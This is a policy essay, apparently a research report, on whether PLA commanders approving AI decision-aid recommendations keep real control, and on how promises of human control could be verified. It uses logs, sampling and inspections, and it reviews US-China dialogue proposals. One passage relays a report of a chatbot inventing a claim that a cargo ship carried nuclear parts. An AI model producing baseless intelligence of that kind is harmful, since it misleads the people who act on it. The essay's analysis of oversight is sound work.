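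The result shows that military personnel don't automatically defer to a machine, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. Suppose they approve 80 per cent of strikes proposed by human analysts and 70 per cent of those proposed by software (both figures are invented). They are more sceptical of the software, but 70 per cent could still be far too high if half its proposals are wrong. The finding about detail is similarly ambiguous, because extra information can raise approval of bad recommendations as well as good ones.

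Surveys of American officers also suggest caution. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reported that service members question the merits of working in teams with machines, and that their trust depends on a system's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) describes an October 2023 experiment that measured what shapes trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The trust officers report can differ from how they act on a system's recommendations.

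None of these experiments measured how officers use a language model, the technology behind the PLA's digital chief of staff. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on people who use such models for office and research tasks. Fluent assistance made them feel strongly that they understood the material, but they learned the least. If officers respond the same way, a commander could feel well informed after reading a clear summary of the ship's track and still know nothing about the two reports behind it.

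### The argument from speed

PLA doctrine emphasizes faster decisions. If software produces recommendations faster but the number of reviewers stays the same, each recommendation gets less attention. Jeong and Yeo argue in *Preventing Blind Trust* that under such pressure a decision-maker can quickly become a "passive validator".

The following invented numbers describe a headquarters that reviews recommendations one at a time, first at a moderate pace and then twice as fast.

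| | Moderate pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations per hour | 120 | 240 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations (5%) | 6 | 12 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught per hour | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Errors approved per hour | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Share of all recommendations approved | 97% | 99% |

The number of errors approved is the number of recommendations multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors that reviewers miss. Doubling the pace would double the errors approved from 2.4 to 4.8, even if the reviewers stayed just as alert. They double again, to 9.6, because the reviewers now miss 80 per cent of errors instead of 40. To get back to 2.4 at the higher pace, engineers would have to cut the software's error rate from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent.

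The last row assumes that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation. The approval rate rises only from 97 to 99 per cent, although four times as many errors get through. A general who looked only at that rate would not notice the problem and might even think the software had improved.

The argument depends on the assumption that reviewers catch far fewer errors when they are rushed, which the experiments support only weakly. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined shorter time limits with hidden features. They did not test the effect of time limits alone, and no participant had to keep working for an hour.

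Reporting from real wars is also inconclusive. Jeong and Yeo cite reports that Israeli operators spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing each target proposed by Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick reviews were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required under their rules of engagement. If so, the most important human decision was setting that threshold, which happened before any operator reviewed a particular target.

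A faster headquarters can also lose control even if every target it approves is correct. Shereshevsky points out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. He contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, which would be more than 18,000 a year. Officers could approve all of these without any of them having decided that the war should involve so many strikes. His argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that armies might cause as much destruction without such software.

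### Whether software gives officers more time to think

A good decision aid could strengthen control by doing routine work and leaving people more time for judgement. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that AI makes predictions easier to produce but makes good data and clear human judgement more valuable. For example, a commander whose program estimates how likely a ship is to be a destroyer still has to decide how much risk to a ferry is worth accepting.

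Brookings (2020) makes a similar argument but adds that automating parts of a decision can make it harder for an organisation to reach that decision. In the ship example, a quick identification might leave the commander, the political commissar and Beijing more time to argue about whether to fire. The delay would frustrate the PLA but improve human control, provided they argue about the evidence as well as the politics.

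The people in charge choose whether to use the saved time for judgement. Kahn and colleagues report that with the Maven Smart System, only 20 people in a US Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. They also describe Maven as a key part of how the United States struck thousands of targets in Iran in a short time. These figures don't show how carefully anyone checked the targets, but they suggest that a military may use much of the time and staff it saves to carry out more strikes.

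The invented headquarters could use better software to reduce errors at the same pace or to work faster. Suppose a new version cuts the error rate from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. At 120 recommendations an hour, with reviewers still catching 60 per cent of errors, they would approve 1.2 errors an hour instead of 2.4. If the general uses the new version to double the pace, and the catch rate falls to 20 per cent, they would approve 4.8 errors an hour, twice as many as with the old version.

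The trial of the Chinese chief of staff does not show whether PLA commanders who approve a machine's advice are in control. Press accounts report faster decisions but do not indicate that commanders used the saved seconds to check the advice. A doctrine that values acting before the enemy gives them a reason to use that time to act sooner instead.

### Whether the party would keep people in charge

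The Communist Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces, which gives it its own reason to resist automation. Chen said this was why the AI commander stayed in a laboratory.

However, the party can keep command even if no one checks the software's advice carefully. It may even see an officer who always follows approved software as safer than one who trusts his own judgement. The party's interest in keeping command makes software less likely to launch a major attack by itself, but it does little to make the person who approves the attack more careful.

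Personal responsibility might lead a commander to check a machine's advice. An officer who expects punishment for sinking a ferry has a strong reason to ask for another satellite photograph. But the Australian Army Research Centre describes the pessimists' argument that people who can blame their tools have less incentive to prevent mistakes. It also mentions the fear of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers lose the ability to make ethical judgements because software leaves them with less practice. Which effect is stronger in the PLA would depend largely on whether its inspectors accept a software recommendation as an excuse.

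### What training and design can do

The West Point results are encouraging about training, subject to the qualifications above. The cadets knew much more about AI than the civilians, were more worried about its dangers, and were less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people.

A short course on AI could increase officers' reliance on its advice rather than reduce it. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice more often than those with almost none. The survey didn't track individuals as they learned, so it doesn't prove that a little training increases reliance. But it is a reason for the PLA, or any military, to test officers after a course instead of assuming it worked.

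The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still under testing. Among the civilians, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-founded trust, and in real life it often would be. In the experiment, though, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the one "still under testing". Officers who have learned to rely on test results can be misled when somebody exaggerates those results, and PLA units have an incentive to exaggerate them.

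A careful officer may also have orders to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could require personnel to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The resulting error would come from the organisation, so training individuals would not fix it.

Interface design has better experimental support, though most of it comes from outside the military. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. In the ship example, a paragraph explaining why the track looks like a destroyer would probably make the commander more confident without helping him check the identification. Showing him the two original reports, with their times and positions, would let him see in seconds that the match was a guess.

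Asking officers to decide before they see the recommendation also helps, but doing so for every case would be impossible at 120 recommendations an hour. A headquarters could require it for attacks near civilian shipping, or for a random sample of cases, and record how often the officer and the software disagreed. It could also insert a few false recommendations to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. All of these measures slow the headquarters down, so their use would show how much speed its commanders were willing to give up for control.

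### More than holding the button

Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, thinks it is too narrow to focus on the moment when a person approves a machine's advice. His essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), says that militaries embed AI at many points in complex systems of people and machines, and have to manage the whole system. He writes that AI's role at the strategic level is therefore not simply a matter of "controlling the button" or "replacing decision-making".

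Qi's essay shows that a scholar at a leading Chinese university can publicly describe the problem as much broader than final approval, though it doesn't state government policy. He also warns that fast-moving combat could exceed commanders' control or "seduce" them into letting an isolated incident grow into a confrontation.

He worries about leaders who rely too much on recommendations from AI, or from organisations or personnel that AI supports, which broadens what counts as machine advice. A general who refuses to look at any planning software might still approve a brief that a staff officer drafted with a language model. The general would not know that he was judging a machine's advice, so a course on automation bias would be of little use to him.

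The same problem can weaken the PLA's system of shared command. Suppose a commander and a political commissar each catch 60 per cent of errors. If they judge independently, only 16 per cent of errors will get past both of them (0.4 × 0.4). If they look at the same merged track and miss the same errors, 40 per cent will get past them, as many as would get past one of them alone.

Someone also decides what reaches the commander. In the ship example, the recognition model gave the track a score of 92 per cent. If headquarters had set the software to forward only tracks above 95 per cent, the commander would never have seen a recommendation to attack. If the limit had been 80 per cent, he would have seen many more recommendations, with less time for each. The officer or engineer who chose the limit may have had more influence over the attack than the commander who approved it.

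Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion on technical grounds in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They argue that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" do not reflect how systems behave, because software that advises commanders can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. Its performance can also drift in ways that operators cannot detect. They want closer oversight of any AI-dependent system that has some autonomy and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, even if a human supervises it. These criteria could cover the software in the ship example, which most of China's commitments leave out.

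*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also urges governments to study how these systems affect what commanders see and how quickly they act.

A commander's final approval prevents software from firing because of a fault that any person would notice, and it gives a cautious commander the chance to wait. But it amounts to control only if he can check the advice and refuse it, and if other people have made sensible choices about what the software collects, merges and forwards. The Chinese position guarantees that a person gives the order to fire, but not that these conditions are met.

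### How far the results apply to the PLA

None of the military participants in these experiments were Chinese. The cadets and war college officers were American, and the other military sample was Israeli. The only Chinese participants were civilians in the nine-country survey. Some of them may also have been in the younger group that Kahn and colleagues compared with the cadets.

The general findings probably apply to the PLA, since nothing suggests that its officers can check evidence they cannot see or are immune to time pressure. The exact rates are much less likely to apply. West Point cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and Israeli personnel distrusted software, but neither result is enough to predict how Chinese officers would behave.

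Incentives may matter more than nationality. The cadets received a few bonus points for completing the survey, so they lost nothing by disagreeing with the AI, whereas a PLA officer who overrules software may have to justify the decision to an inspector.

Kania notes that the PLA designed its joint command centres to run in peacetime much as they would in war, a principle it calls "peace-war integration" (平战结合). The same staff could therefore see thousands of mostly correct machine recommendations before a war began. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A theatre command with reliable software might therefore be less prepared for the software's first serious mistake than a command whose software had often failed in training.

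A Chinese military academy could give its cadets a test similar to the West Point survey, which took a median of 12 minutes. A more demanding version would test commanders and commissars on the software they use, showing them the recommendation first and raising the pace until they stopped catching errors. The PLA would then know how many recommendations an hour its officers can control.

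## Whether a promise of human control could be verified

The PLA could test how well its officers check software, but it would have little reason to show foreigners the results. China has not promised that every officer who approves a strike will have the time and information to check the software's advice. If it did, other governments would want *verification*, a way to check the promise without relying on China's word alone. They would have to find out how people and software work together inside a secret headquarters. Arms-control researchers have proposed several methods that could help, but most of these researchers had autonomous weapons in mind, and the methods work less well for decision aids.

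### Why counting missiles is easier

Inspectors can count missile launchers and measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which distinguishes power station fuel from bomb material. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation.

Human control of a decision aid depends on software settings, procedures and habits. In the ship example, the requirement for the commander's approval could be a single setting in the planning software. An engineer could switch it on for the inspectors and off an hour after they left, and the missile battery would look the same. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), a group of academics who want limits on military robots, called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous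 option, and expected states to find any attempt far too intrusive.

Procedures are just as easy to change, since a headquarters can keep one set of orders for peacetime and another for war. A commander's habits may leave no trace. The approval setting could stay on throughout a campaign while the commander approved every recommendation within two seconds.

Proving that control is real would also expose military secrets. To show that the commander could have noticed the ferry, China would have to produce the drone's report and the satellite photograph, which would reveal how good its sensors are and how quickly its networks relay their data. An enemy who learned that Chinese officers rarely question a merged track would know how to deceive them. The United States would have the same problem if it had to prove how carefully its officers use Maven.

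States have often made arms-control agreements without solving such problems. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and reports that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. Strong inspection rights may not help much either. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspected violators, but none has ever taken place.

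### What there would be to check

A government could offer several kinds of evidence of its good faith, but most reveal more about a weapon than about a decision aid.

| Evidence | What it could show about an autonomous weapon | What it could show about a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Whether a person must approve each attack | Whether an officer must check the advice first |
| Legal review | Whether lawyers examined how the weapon selects targets | Whether lawyers thought the software needed a review at all |
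| Test record | How often the weapon chose the wrong target | How often officers caught the software's mistakes, if anyone measured it |
| Log of decisions | Whether a person ordered each attack | What that person saw, how long he took and how often he refused |
| Conduct in war | Whether the weapon went on attacking after it lost contact with its operator | How fast the strikes came, which could have several explanations |

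Legal reviews show why a promise of human control would be hard to verify. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined, requires states to review the legality of new weapons and new means or methods of warfare. It does not require them to publish the reviews, and a defence ministry could decide that a program for ranking options is not a weapon, means or method of warfare and so needs no review.

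Evidence about one stage of a system's life is also a poor guide to the others. AutoPractices, a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark that covers decision aids as well as weapons, divides that life into nine stages, from before development, through procurement, testing and training, to use in battle and finally retirement. A headquarters could buy well-tested software and then train its officers badly, and an inspector who had seen only the test record would judge the system too favorably.

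### Records of who approved what

Since nobody can prove that software lacks an autonomous option, ICRAC proposed checking after an attack that a person had been in the loop. States would keep tamper-proof records of every engagement and show particular ones to a treaty organisation on request. Altmann (2024) makes a similar argument about armed uncrewed vehicles in *Verification Is Possible*.

One way to build such a log is to use a *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file to identify it. Changing even one letter in the file produces a different hash.

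1. When an officer approves a strike, the software records the time, the officer's identity, the recommendation and what was on the screen.
2. It calculates a hash of that record and combines it with the hashes of all the earlier ones, so nobody can alter or remove an old record without changing the combined hash.
3. Every day, the headquarters sends the latest combined hash to an outside body, which can't read anything about the strikes from it.
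4. If another government questions a strike, the state hands over that one record along with the hashes of the others. The outside body checks that together they still produce the combined hash it received at the time.

If the hashes match, nobody has changed the record since the headquarters sent its hash, but the record may have been false from the start. If staff use the commander's password to approve strikes while he is asleep, the log will list those approvals as his. The log also omits any strike that the headquarters ran through a second system.

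The main question about an armed drone is whether a person ordered the attack, and an accurate log would show that. A log is less useful for a decision aid, where it is already known that a person approves the strike. In the ship example, it would show that the commander gave his approval at 09:46. To find out whether he could have spotted the ferry, an inspector would need the drone's report, the photograph, the time of each and a record of why the software merged them. A log that detailed would also reveal what Chinese sensors can see.

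China could offer a redacted log that gave only the age of each report, how long the track was on the screen and whether the commander opened the original reports. The log would not show whether those reports contained anything useful to him.

### How many records an inspector would need

An inspector would not have to read the whole log. Suppose that 2 per cent of strikes skipped human review and the inspector picks records at random. Each record has a 98 per cent chance of being in order, so the chance that *n* records are all in order is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, that figure has to fall to 5 per cent or less:

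n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The inspector therefore needs 149 records. The number rises quickly as violations become rarer.

| Share of strikes that skipped review | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |

In a large campaign, an inspector would need about 149 records, whether there were 10,000 strikes or a million. A short clash would require a much larger share of the records. If two strikes out of 100 skipped review, the inspector would need 78 of the 100 records, and few governments would hand over that much of a battle's records.

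Finding no violations would not prove compliance either. If all 149 records were in order, the inspector could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2 per cent of strikes had skipped review. In a campaign of 10,000 strikes, almost 200 could still have skipped it.

This assumes that the log is complete and accurate. Suppose 200 of 10,000 strikes went unreviewed and the staff left 150 of those out of the log. Only 50 of the remaining 9,850 records would show a violation, and an inspector who sampled 149 records would have a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the staff left out all 200, or recorded a false approval for each, the inspector would find no violations however many records he read.

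He could test for missing records by listing strikes that outsiders already know about from satellite images, wreckage or news reports, and asking for the record of each. If 10 per cent of all strikes were missing from the log, a list of 30 known strikes would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time, provided the missing strikes were as likely as any others to be on the list. But outsiders may not know about a missile strike that sinks a ship far out at sea.

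Recommendations that officers refused are some of the most important entries in a decision aid's log, but they leave no strike damage that an inspector could check against the log. A state that wanted its officers to look careful could invent some refusals. Even honest figures would be hard to interpret. In the hypothetical headquarters described earlier, where errors quadrupled when the pace doubled, an inspector who sampled 149 recommendations would expect four or five refusals at the moderate pace and one or two at double the pace, a difference he could easily miss.

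### Watching the tests

An inspector could learn more from watching officers use the software than from reading about it afterwards. The two sides might agree on a scenario built from invented sensor data, so that the test revealed no secrets. The inspectors would plant errors, such as a ferry and a destroyer shown as one ship, and count how many the officers caught when working at different speeds. This would measure human control directly, because the inspectors would know the right answers.

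The host government would still choose the officers, who would know that foreigners were watching. It could also install different software the next day. Inspectors could compare a hash of the version they had tested with a hash of the version in the headquarters, but every routine update would change the hash, so they would have to return after each one. The results would be sensitive, because an enemy could use them to judge how hard to press the officers.

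A military has to plan for checks like these before it buys the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that American buyers adopt standards for "monitorability" as well as reliability. Without such standards, suppliers may deliver programs that keep no useful logs. The published studies of Chinese tenders do not show whether PLA buyers ask for these logs.

Chips might do part of an inspector's job. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may wish to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop "in some sense". The technology may take several years to develop, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*. A chip could prove that a program waits for a person's command, as the software in the ship example already does, but it could not show whether the person understood what he was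 approving, which is harder to verify.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls whistleblower programmes a likely key part of verification and suggests that international authorities could interview staff. An officer who used the planning software every day could describe how the commander really treats its advice, which logs would not show. But a PLA officer who told foreign inspectors that his general approves everything the software recommends would risk his career and probably his freedom, so interviews would mostly produce the official answer.

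### Declarations and what outsiders can see for themselves

Governments can also voluntarily exchange information, such as which decisions they never leave to software or how they train officers to question it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) catalogued measures of this kind for military AI, with the opportunities and downsides of each. Unofficial exchanges have already produced glossaries on both sides, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has since gained ten terms.

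A declaration does not prove that China is complying with it, but later evidence could show that it was false. If China declared that its commanders can always see the separate reports behind a merged track, a leaked manual or a defector's account that showed otherwise would be evidence that the declaration was false. China has made no such statement about decision aids, so the same manual would show only that the software was badly designed.

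Outsiders can look for contradictions in tenders, exercise reports and the military press, though these sources all have weaknesses. War would add physical evidence. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, draws on drone forensics to argue for checking after the event whether states have broken restrictions on autonomous weapons. Investigators who recover a missile's electronics may be able to work out whether it chose its own target. They would learn much less about the program that recommended the strike, because it ran in a headquarters hundreds of kilometres away.

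The pace of a campaign is another clue. Suppose outsiders count 2,400 strikes in ten hours and believe that ten officers approved them. Each officer would have approved 24 an hour, with at most two and a half minutes for each strike on average. But outsiders would have to guess the number of officers, and the officers might have approved fixed targets such as bridges and runways weeks earlier. A very fast campaign is a reason for suspicion but far from proof. Outsiders lack even this clue about the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979.

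Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, are more optimistic about combining methods. They argue that records, routine inspections and national intelligence together should deter cheating, since intelligence should reveal any prohibited activity large enough to be a serious strategic threat. They think no state would risk exposure for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Their argument about autonomous weapons fits decision aids badly, because a headquarters can stop checking its software's advice without building, moving or testing anything, and PLA doctrine treats faster decisions as the way to win.

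### The weaker steps on offer

Most current proposals are for confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding but do not prove that anyone has kept a promise. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the AI incident channel that the US and China agreed to set up in September 2026 as one of these measures, because it has no means of verification or enforcement.

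An American near-miss shows what such a channel might be for. The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) relays a CNN report that American special operations analysts used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. If the account is right, the software was purely a decision aid, and human review caught its error with very little time to spare.

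Qi Haotian, whose essay appears in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, wants a crisis channel with the narrow purpose of establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", leaving the question of blame for later. Messages would follow a short template covering the time window, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who was responsible, any signs of spoofing, and steps taken to contain the problem.

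If American troops had boarded the cargo ship, Washington could have used this channel to tell Beijing within minutes that they had been sent because of a faulty AI report. Beijing could not have checked this, but it might have waited before responding. Qi's template would be more useful for decision aids if it had another line stating whether a person approved the action and what information that person had, although the answer would still be an unverified claim.

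Dong Ting, another contributor to the collection, shows why unverified messages can still be useful. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, an important message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963 and used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. More than once, the link gave leaders a few hours to think, though it settled none of their disputes.

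China's system of command may make a fast communication channel hard to use. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in the Straits Times' Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the February 2023 balloon incident. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Beijing also suspended a military hotline in August 2022, and contacts through it were limited even after the two sides agreed to restore it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

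The new AI channel has more basic gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Those rules would not cover mistakes made inside a PLA headquarters.

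CSET thinks binding commitments are unlikely, but that continued talks could help establish technical minimum standards and norms for decision aids. For the ship software, sensible standards might require it to display the age and source of each report, let an officer separate a merged track, and keep a log. An inspector could see these features in a demonstration with invented data. PLA units would also have to write the requirements into their contracts, so they might start to appear in public tenders. The standards couldn't ensure that officers would use the features when rushed.

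In September 2026, two participants in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to Reuters, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, or attacking nuclear command systems, on its own. He also called for protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and for a military hotline for AI incidents.

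These red lines cover only what a machine does alone, so an officer who approved a disastrous cyberattack on bad advice would not cross any of them. Jiang's other proposal addresses the central problem with decision aids. He wants the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. The definition would have to settle whether a commander given one recommendation and two minutes to consider it is in control. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

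CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) suggests working-level talks on nuclear operations, in which experts from both governments would work out what the pledge on nuclear weapons means in practice. It also suggests expanding the talks to conventional weapons. *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, a Breaking Defense article by three CNAS researchers, proposes that the experts also work on verification.

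Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the same collection as Qi, proposes breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios down into steps of deployment and decision-making, then looking for the risks in each. This would bring decision aids into the discussion, because the steps before a launch order include reading the warning data and judging whether an attack is real. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic.

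The American and Chinese analysts disagree about where to begin. CNAS calls military AI the most tractable issue the two governments could discuss. Sun would deepen the principles the governments already share before "rushing into substantive military dialogues". Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, also prefers to start with less sensitive subjects, such as safety principles and best practices, and to identify the areas where cooperation is not feasible. A theatre command's targeting software would almost certainly be in one of those areas.

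### Why both governments distrust transparency

Some of China's objections come from its position as the weaker nuclear power. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes concern that American AI surveillance could find China's land and sea nuclear launch facilities and threaten its ability to retaliate. A country that protects its missiles partly by hiding them has more to lose from showing inspectors how its command system works. Yuan also reports that Chinese analysts worry that neither side can accurately judge the basis of the other's AI decisions, because AI systems are opaque, and that this makes a crisis more dangerous. Secrecy about who reviews those decisions adds to the danger, which gives China a reason to be more open.

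Beijing also suspects American motives. Xiao writes that China sees American technology controls as an effort to contain its AI development. Inspectors who learned which chips and models a headquarters depends on would also learn which ones to restrict. Chinese officials argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. According to Huxiu, the two sides have not agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China opposes letting one side decide alone.

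American doubts are mostly about whether China would keep its word. CNAS favours talks but describes Beijing's record on earlier bilateral commitments as poor, citing the 2015 cybersecurity agreement. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. The United States would probably also object to intrusive inspections, such as letting PLA officers pick 149 records at random from Maven.

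### Whether an uncheckable promise is worth having

A promise that nobody can check may still work if each side has its own reasons to keep it. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a software error to start a war. A commander who checks a merged track before firing protects his own country from a disaster, whatever the other side does. A public norm would also give a Chinese engineer or staff officer something to cite when asking for a log or another satellite pass. CNAS adds that the United States would give up little by making the promise, because it already has a policy on the military use of AI, and that talks could help each side distinguish the other's accidents from its deliberate acts.

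Careful checking can make an attack harder, however. Suppose the PLA needs 15 minutes to find and attack a moving ship, and a proper check of the evidence adds five. The ship could then be anywhere in an area about 1.8 times as large, and the attacker may need more missiles. A side that secretly dropped the check would avoid this disadvantage. If each side suspects the other of doing so, both have a reason to stop checking.

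The same promise would also expose the United States to more public scrutiny than China. Americans learned about the cargo ship because four people talked to CNN. A similar mistake in the PLA would be much less likely to reach the public, so China could gain a reputation for restraint without changing how its headquarters work, while the United States had to answer for every mistake that leaked. Qi accepts that recognising a common risk is not enough to overcome the suspicion between the two countries.

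Which argument is stronger depends on how much a side would lose by keeping the promise while the other cheated. A military would lose very little by requiring software to show the age and source of every report, and it would be wise to do so even after learning that its rival did not. The same is true of requiring leaders to see independent evidence before they act on a nuclear warning, as long as their forces could survive the delay. But in a naval war, a fleet that reviewed every target for at least five minutes might lose ships to an enemy that did not, so without verification neither side is likely to follow such a rule for long.
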